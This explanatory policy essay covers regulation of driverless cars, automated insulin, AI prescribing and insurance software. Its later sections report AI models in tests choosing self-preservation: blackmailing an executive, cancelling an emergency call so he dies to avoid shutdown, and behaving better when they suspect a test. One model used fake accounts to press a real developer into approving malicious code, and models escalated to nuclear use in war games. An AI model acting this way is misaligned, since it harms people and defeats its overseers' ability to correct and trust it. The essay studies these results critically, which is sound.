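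The immunity would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, because her job was to monitor the car. It also would not cover a motorist using driver assistance. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

Under the Act, a company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information, or withholds information the regulator has required. Senior managers can be guilty too, and a more serious offence applies if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A false crash report like Cruise's would probably qualify. A briefing that left out the dragging might not, unless the regulator had already demanded a full account. American prosecutors also secured a penalty for Cruise's report, but they charged only the company.

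The government can also appoint inspectors to investigate crashes without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. They can enter premises and demand evidence, but their purpose is to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again. Engineers may speak more openly to such an inspector than to a detective, and competitors can learn from one company's mistake. The police can still investigate separately.

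Under a British law from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the people the car injures and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A bereaved family would not have to prove that the software was defective.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the system is not yet working. Much of the Act needs detailed regulations, and the government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 ministers said they would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the Act. How strict the full system is will depend heavily on the safety principles, because the Act doesn't specify how a company must prove that its software matches a careful and competent driver.

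### California's permits

In California, a company needs one DMV permit to test cars with no driver, another to offer them to the public, and the utilities commission's permission to charge for rides. The DMV can restrict a permit, or suspend it immediately if it finds a danger to the public, as it did with Cruise.

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The restriction covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo said there were no injuries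 or collisions, and then paused its driverless freeway rides in other states as well.

This was the second such pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and began bringing back freeway rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

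Waymo's good safety record covers only surface streets, so it isn't evidence that the cars are safe on freeways. A car that enters a closed lane at 65 mph could kill several construction workers, and the DMV was right to restrict freeway driving before that happened. It still let Waymo carry passengers on city streets, where the evidence is much better.

Police in California could not write an ordinary ticket to a car with no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets them send the company a notice that its car has broken the rules. The notice carries no fine, so any consequence depends on the DMV, which can take the notice into account when it reviews the company's permit.

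### Federal reporting, recalls and Congress

No federal agency approves a driverless car before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. Many of those standards assume a driver. In September 2026, the day after Tesla began offering rides in its Cybercab, NHTSA began investigating whether the car complies, since it has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026).

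Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but not how many miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that other companies don't, so it couldn't calculate their crash rates. Its researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records. Requiring every company to report its driverless miles would be a cheap and obvious improvement.

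NHTSA's strongest tool is the recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. Waymo's recall over school buses shows the tool's limits. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymos kept passing such buses, so the company recalled its software and completed the update on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix had worked. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in the inquiry happened after the update was completed.

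In one of the incidents, a Waymo in Austin stopped behind the bus, got help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Investigators will need to know what the operator told the car. If the operator wrongly said the way was clear, the remedy may be better training or a better view of the scene. If the operator gave correct advice and the car drove on anyway, the software is at fault. The British system would make a licensed operator responsible for this kind of oversight, whereas an American recall mainly addresses the vehicle.

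California acted within a week of the construction incident on Route 101. The school bus problem has lasted more than a year, partly because NHTSA has no permit it can suspend and must usually establish a defect before it can order a recall.

Congress does not appear to have passed any general law on driverless cars. In 2017 the House of Representatives approved the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for these cars, but the bill died in the Senate. A 2026 version would require a company to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its system is safe enough to use. That would improve on self-certification if NHTSA had the staff and authority to reject weak safety cases. But if a federal law had also taken away California's power to restrict permits without giving NHTSA a similar power, no American regulator could have taken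 Waymo's cars off the freeway in six days.

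## Medical systems that dose, prescribe or refuse care

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a company that wants to sell an automated insulin system must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the system is safe and effective. States license the people who prescribe drugs, and insurance law governs decisions about whether to pay for care. An insulin overdose can kill within hours, while a drug that a patient should have stopped taking may do its damage over weeks. When an insurer stops paying for care, it may be impossible to tell whether that contributed to a later death.

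### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. An automated system can supply it. Every five minutes, a sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading, and a pump adjusts the flow of insulin. Later readings reflect the effect and guide further adjustments. Most users still have to tell the system when they eat, because injected insulin works too slowly to match the rise in glucose after a meal.

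These decisions are autonomous in the strict sense, and hundreds of thousands of people use systems that make them. Control-IQ, an algorithm made by the US company Tandem, normally follows the rules below. Glucose is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the usual target range is 70 to 180.

| Predicted glucose in 30 minutes | What Control-IQ does |
|---|---|
| 70 or below | Stops the background insulin |
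| Above 70, up to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| Between 112.5 and 160 | Leaves it at the user's preset rate |
| 160 or above | Increases it |
| 180 or above | Can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour |

Too much insulin is dangerous because it lowers blood glucose, which the brain depends on. As glucose falls, a person becomes confused, then may have a seizure or lose consciousness, and someone who is asleep may not notice the early signs. Insulin cannot be removed once it is in the body, and a dose keeps working for several hours. Too little insulin is also dangerous. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so an interruption of a few hours can start ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood.

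Several limits reduce the risk of an overdose. Control-IQ's extra dose is only 60% of the amount its formula calculates, and if the sensor stops sending readings for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to its preset rate. But these limits can't fully protect against an inaccurate sensor. Suppose that one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the sensor reads 300 when the true level is 120 (all invented figures). Bringing 300 down to a target of 110 would take 3.8 units. Control-IQ would give 60% of that, about 2.3 units, which is enough to lower glucose by 114 mg/dL. The user would need sugar quickly, even though the algorithm had worked as designed.

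On average, automated insulin systems clearly help. Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, gave Control-IQ to 112 people and a sensor and pump without the automation to 56 others. The Control-IQ group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was about 2.6 hours a day. The Control-IQ group also spent slightly less time with low glucose. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia, but one person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after a problem with the pump's tubing. The trial was far too small and short to measure a rare cause of death.

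Most of the deaths that manufacturers have reported to the FDA seem to involve parts other than the algorithm. In 2020 the agency announced a recall of Medtronic pumps, including the first automated model it had approved, because a broken ring could let the insulin cartridge come loose, causing the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic knew of 2,175 injuries and one death. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors were giving false low readings, and reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. A false low reading can lead a person or an algorithm to withhold needed insulin. The reports don't establish how many of the people who died were using an automated system, or that the sensor caused any of the deaths.

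### Approval, updates and reports

The FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019 in a new category for dosing software that works with compatible sensors and pumps from different makers. Later products in the category can be sold if their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meet the category's special requirements, which include clinical data.

Significant changes to the software normally need a new FDA review, but since 2022 US law has let a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes with its original application. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asked makers of AI devices to describe each planned change, how they would test it and what harm it might do. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This is a sensible compromise for software that improves with data, and it is much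 stricter than the federal rules for robotaxi software.

A review of the dosing algorithm can miss a fault elsewhere in the system. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app for insulin pumps that kept crashing and restarting. Each restart made the phone contact the pump again, which drained the pump's battery until it could shut down and stop delivering insulin. The FDA counted 224 injuries and no deaths.

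Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. No one has to prove the cause first, so the FDA can spot a pattern early. But the reports can't show how often a device causes deaths.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) describes the aim as prescribing "without physician involvement", which is planned for later stages. Seven months after the launch, a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the AI had provided only decision support.

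The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the renewal process. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. A chatbot then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

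The agreement reduces human review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would check each renewal before it went to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000, afterwards. Doctors would then review a monthly sample of 5–10%. The state has since tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and the state must give its approval, before they stop checking that group in advance.

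Even a group of 250 renewals without a dangerous error would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, by the same reasoning as for driverless cars. That rate might be tolerable for allergy pills, but for blood thinners it could mean a dangerous renewal for one patient in 83.

### Which drugs the system can renew

The list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office relies on the last exclusion to argue that Doctronic doesn't always need a patient's full medical record. But the same memorandum proposes requiring current blood test results on file before patients renew certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone,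 a blood pressure drug. All of these drugs were on the list, so it evidently didn't exclude every drug that needs routine monitoring.

The missing information matters because the pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected but not how their health has changed since. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that patients' conditions have often changed after six months. For example, a blood thinner can become dangerous if someone develops a stomach ulcer. In the May memorandum, the office proposed that the chatbot ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and pass the case to a doctor if they answer yes to any of these. The state has also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache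 drug, from the list.

The office replies, fairly, to its critics that ordinary practice is often no better informed. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days based on the pharmacy's own records, and busy clinics approve many renewals with little individual review. But the office concedes that up-to-date records matter most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. It recommended that Doctronic offer patients a free video appointment or a way to share their records, but let them decline both.

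### The first results

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were overly cautious.

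The 97% figure is biased upward because only the cases in which the first doctor had doubts went to a second, so the second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send another doctor a random sample of the cases in which the first doctor agreed with the AI. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has ordered an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, notes that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

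The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. They could catch faulty reasoning but, like the AI, would probably have missed an ulcer that a patient hadn't mentioned. A blood test or a full medical record would do more to prevent that kind of error than a second reader would.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found that the system was vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the programme was helping patients.

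In April, 11 of the medical board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. Officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the trial was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of the first phase but not of the later ones. The American College of Physicians (2026) has since urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

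Doctronic's agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless Utah extended it. The state does not appear to have announced that any group of drugs has left the first phase, but it is expanding the wider programme. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported new trials in October, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The acne trial lets an AI issue first prescriptions, though doctors must review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

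### Who answers for a bad renewal

Every prescription carries a doctor's name, but Utah promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Once the AI can send renewals by itself, the named doctor could be someone who never saw the case and whom the licensing authority has agreed not to discipline for being named on it. This weakens the guarantee presented in the state's FAQ that an accountable practitioner is responsible for each order.

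Patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service once said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state's AI office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and now says that companies in the programme can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. They must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves. Doctronic says it has such a policy, but insurance helps a patient only after someone has established that the company is responsible. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a signing doctor is.

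The FDA's role is also unsettled. Utah treats renewals as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts think software that makes treatment decisions is a medical device. The FDA told the Inquirer that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought authorisation. Doctronic's chatbot can renew glipizide, a diabetes pill that, like insulin, can cause dangerously low glucose. It has so far operated without the federal authorisation that a pump that adjusts insulin needs.

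The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would let an AI qualify as a prescriber only if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill had not left committee when Penn LDI, a health policy institute, discussed it. Utah has suggested to its medical board a similar AI licence that would combine FDA evaluation with a "digital residency" under state supervision. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours the technology. Requiring both federal and state permission seems the safest of these approaches, because the FDA is better equipped to test software and the state is better placed to act on complaints.

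### nH Predict and care refusals

Software can also contribute to a death by helping to end care. In November 2023, families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The program compares the patient with records of millions of earlier patients. The families allege in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for older people's care.

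Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy in a nursing home, and his family spent about $150,000 on care until he died in July 2023. Because the family paid for his care, the financial loss is much clearer than any link between the refusal and his death. A patient whose family couldn't pay would be at greater risk.

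UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict is only a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. Reporters at STAT, a health news outlet, found in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the program's estimate. If so, employees formally made the decisions but had very little freedom to depart from the estimate.

The plaintiffs say that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. These figures don't show how often the program was wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. At these rates, about two of every 1,000 refused patients would appeal and probably win, and nobody would know how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong. With so few appeals, an insurer also has little financial reason to check how many of its refusals are wrong.

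In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the families can argue that the company broke a promise that people would decide. No court appears to have ruled yet on the extent to which the program made the decisions.

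### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history. Arizona requires a medical director to review such denials personally, and Texas forbids reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part.

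These laws would have done little for Lokken, who had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of the federal insurance for older people. Federal law overrides most state rules for those plans. Federal officials told the plans in 2024 that an algorithm's prediction could not by itself justify ending nursing-home care. A health professional with suitable expertise must also review any denial based on medical necessity.

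A doctor can sign a refusal with little review, however. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the account is right, the doctors spent far less time on each claim than the 20 seconds the Israeli officer spent on each of Lavender's targets.

A federal bill, H.R. 10210, would require a licensed professional to evaluate the patient independently, without presuming that the AI was right, according to Skeete's summary in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*. It would also require denial notices to disclose the AI's role and the reviewer's credentials. Regulators could enforce the bill more easily if insurers also had to record how long each review took and how often reviewers overruled the software.

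### The cost of a human check

Requiring a person to approve every insulin adjustment would remove most of the benefit, because a sleeping person can't approve a dose every five minutes. It makes more sense for a person to set the limits, respond to alarms and be able to stop the pump.

The human may be less accurate than the machine at diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) described a study in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

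At those rates, a human check could do harm. Suppose the AI diagnoses 100 emergency patients and gets 80 right. A reviewer who corrects half of the 20 mistakes (an invented rate) adds ten correct diagnoses, but wrongly overruling the AI on ten of the other 80 would cancel that gain. Doctors who were right only 47% of the time on their own might well do this, although seeing the AI's reasoning could make them more accurate. Automation bias would instead make the reviewer defer to the AI too often and catch too few mistakes to justify the delay.

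Simulated cases leave out much of what makes medicine difficult. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of Microsoft's test, in which another AI model supplied findings when asked and made up plausible results for tests that the original doctors had never ordered. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and leave before the results come back. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee the right treatment, and the study didn't measure whether anyone lived longer. It is strong evidence for giving doctors such a system, but much weaker evidence for letting the system treat patients alone.

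Delays in getting prescriptions can also harm patients. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year associated with people not taking their medication. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription, including its price. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so this difficulty would account for roughly 375 deaths a year there. A renewal service could prevent only some of them, because it can't make drugs cheaper, and a doctor's review that takes minutes would cause few of them. The case for removing the doctor is stronger if there are too few doctors to keep up, and Utah could show whether that is so by publishing how long patients wait for the review.

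Refusals of care are the easiest decisions to reserve for a human, because an insurer can let software approve claims instantly and send only the proposed refusals to a clinician. If the insurer also keeps paying for care until the clinician decides, the patient doesn't have to pay for it or go without it while waiting.

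## Language models in simulated emergencies and war games

A language model can act on whatever its user connects it to, so nobody can list its decisions in advance. An insulin pump, by contrast, makes one kind of decision, and regulators can examine how it does so before anyone wears it. To test language models, researchers invent an emergency, describe it to the model and record what the model does. In the best-known of these tests, models left a fictional executive to suffocate. In others, models playing national leaders chose to use nuclear weapons. The transcripts show clearly which actions the models chose, but it is much harder to predict from them how models would act in real situations.

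### The emergency alert

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested language models as agents in a fictional company and gave them a motive to act against the people there. The researchers found harmful behaviour across 16 major models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers, according to *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study* in the newsletter bdtechtalks. Triggers included a threat to shut the model down and a conflict between its assigned goal and what the company wanted. An article in Lawfare reports that the goal conflict was enough by itself.

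The main scenario tested blackmail. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These figures don't apply to the lethal scenario.

In the lethal scenario, the model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any that seemed unimportant. The executive in charge of shutting the model down became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, which set off an automatic call to the emergency services. The call had to pass through the model, and most models cancelled it, according to the programmer Simon Willison. When Anthropic told models directly not to endanger people, harmful actions became less common but did not stop.

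Fortune reported that Anthropic called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". The researchers had made one piece of software the only link between a dying man and an ambulance, and had made him the only person threatening that software. The model chose to cancel the emergency call, but the researchers had created the conditions that let it do so. A real company could prevent such a death by letting its software forward emergency calls but not cancel them.

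### What later training changed

These results are now historical, because every model tested has newer successors. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had behaved so badly. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in training, rather than training that had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, in which a model can write something harmful but can't send an email or cancel an alert.

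Researchers think that when a Claude 4 model had tools and a dramatic situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a story and continued it the way such stories usually go. It probably learned the pattern from science fiction about AIs that turn on people. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

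The researchers then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
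| Conversations advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little until they included good reasons for it. The most encouraging result came from conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These conversations look very different from the tests, yet they worked as well as the larger set of examples while using about a twenty-eighth as much text.

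A model can also do well on a test because its training resembled the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios much like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A regulator who saw only the blackmail score would have overestimated how safe Sonnet 4.5 was.

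The tests in the table don't include the emergency alert, so they can't show whether a newer Claude model would cancel it. They also don't cover other companies' models.

Anthropic has meanwhile raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its published account of safety tests on those models. The company attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, which are quite unlike the blackmail scenario.

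### When a model suspects a test

If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as a story, some of the bad results may exaggerate how badly a model would behave in a real office. The results can also look too good if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

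A model's measured rate of harmful acts depends on how often it treats the situation as a test. Let *s* be the share of runs in which it does so, *a* its rate of harmful acts in those runs, and *b* its rate in the others. The measured rate is *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*. Suppose *a* is 5% and *b* is 50% (invented figures, though close to those for Opus 4). Researchers will measure a harmful rate of 41% if the model treats 20% of runs as tests, but 6.8% if it treats 96% of them as tests. In both cases, the model's rate of harmful acts in situations it takes to be real is still 50%.

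Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this question without concluding that it is being evaluated, so 96% is an upper limit for *s* in that test, at least for suspicions that the model wrote down. The figure doesn't show whether the suspicion changed what the model did.

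Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which investigators examine a model's internal workings for signs that awareness of a test influenced a specific choice. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the scores without that estimate. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

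In its written principles, Anthropic tells Claude to "behave as if the consequences may be real". An incident in July 2026 showed that a test can affect people outside it. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real, uninvolved software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

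In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

This weakens the most common excuse for a bad result, that the model was only playing along. A model that mistakes real people for characters in a test is dangerous whatever the reason, and its stated belief that they aren't real may not explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves more suspicion, because a model may behave well only when it detects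 a test. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training improved or because they recognised that they were being tested.

### Nuclear war games

A model has little reason to treat anything as real in a war game between two fictional countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), the usual starting point for this research, found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

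Payne, of King's College London, thought these earlier games were too short and simple for reputation and learning to matter, and designed a longer one. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

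On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, each with a description, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option for severity but did not show the models the scores.

| Highest level reached (share of each model's games) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
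|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield use of nuclear weapons (450) or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of the games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, and much of the press coverage focused on it. But two of the options above 450 were a threat (850) and a final warning (950), and in one game Claude described an 850 threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". A game in which one side went straight from conventional fighting to a threat would still count towards the 95%, so the share of games in which someone fired a nuclear weapon may be lower.

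GPT-5.2's behavior varied most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it reached 450 in only 17% of them and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won 75% of them. Payne suggests that its training had taught it restraint that gives way when defeat looks certain. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed, but a safety test that gave GPT-5.2 unlimited time would clearly have missed this large change in behavior.

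### What the game rewarded

The rules encouraged escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. A model trying to win therefore had a good reason to choose a more severe action than it expected from its opponent, whatever it had learned about nuclear war.

This may also help explain why no model made any concession, even when it was losing, a result Payne found "somewhat alarming". The game offered eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler possibility is that conceding meant losing territory for no reward. A version of the game that gave both sides credit for avoiding war would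 help distinguish between these explanations.

The game also included random accidents. When a model took an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The game told only that model that the change was an accident. Accidents twice turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war, once from the final warning and once from a large but limited nuclear campaign. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

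*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and argues that Payne's totals for each model should not include them. The criticism is right. The table gives GPT-5.2 a 14% rate of all-out war, although Payne explains in the text that both of its all-out wars were accidents. Claude's 0% is also partly luck, since Claude often stopped at a threat of strategic attack, and a two-step accident would have turned that into all-out war.

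Panda and Reddie (2026) raise a broader objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Military planners use war games to study how people make decisions under pressure, but they argue that a game between two language models produces information only about language models. They also suggest that the models escalate because of the text they learn from. The famous books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and far fewer works explain how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials voice their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them.

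Their objection is convincing against using the 95% figure to predict what presidents would do. It matters less for judging how a model would behave as an adviser, because a government would then need to know the model's own tendencies. But Payne's game doesn't test advice either, since no person read the model's recommendation, argued with it or rejected it. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

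### Human control of nuclear launches

Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. American law deals mainly with control of the weapons rather than with this advice. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the provision is a statement of policy, nobody outside the government has an obvious way to enforce it. The American and Chinese leaders' agreement on human control of nuclear decisions is similarly general.

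The principle of positive human action covers the last step of a launch, but AI could affect the decision much earlier. Software that analyses radar and satellite data might report an attack that isn't happening, like the false missile track that a Patriot battery fired at in 2003. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning, a human would still have made the decision and officers would carry it out by positive human action, so the launch would meet the safeguard as Congress described it.

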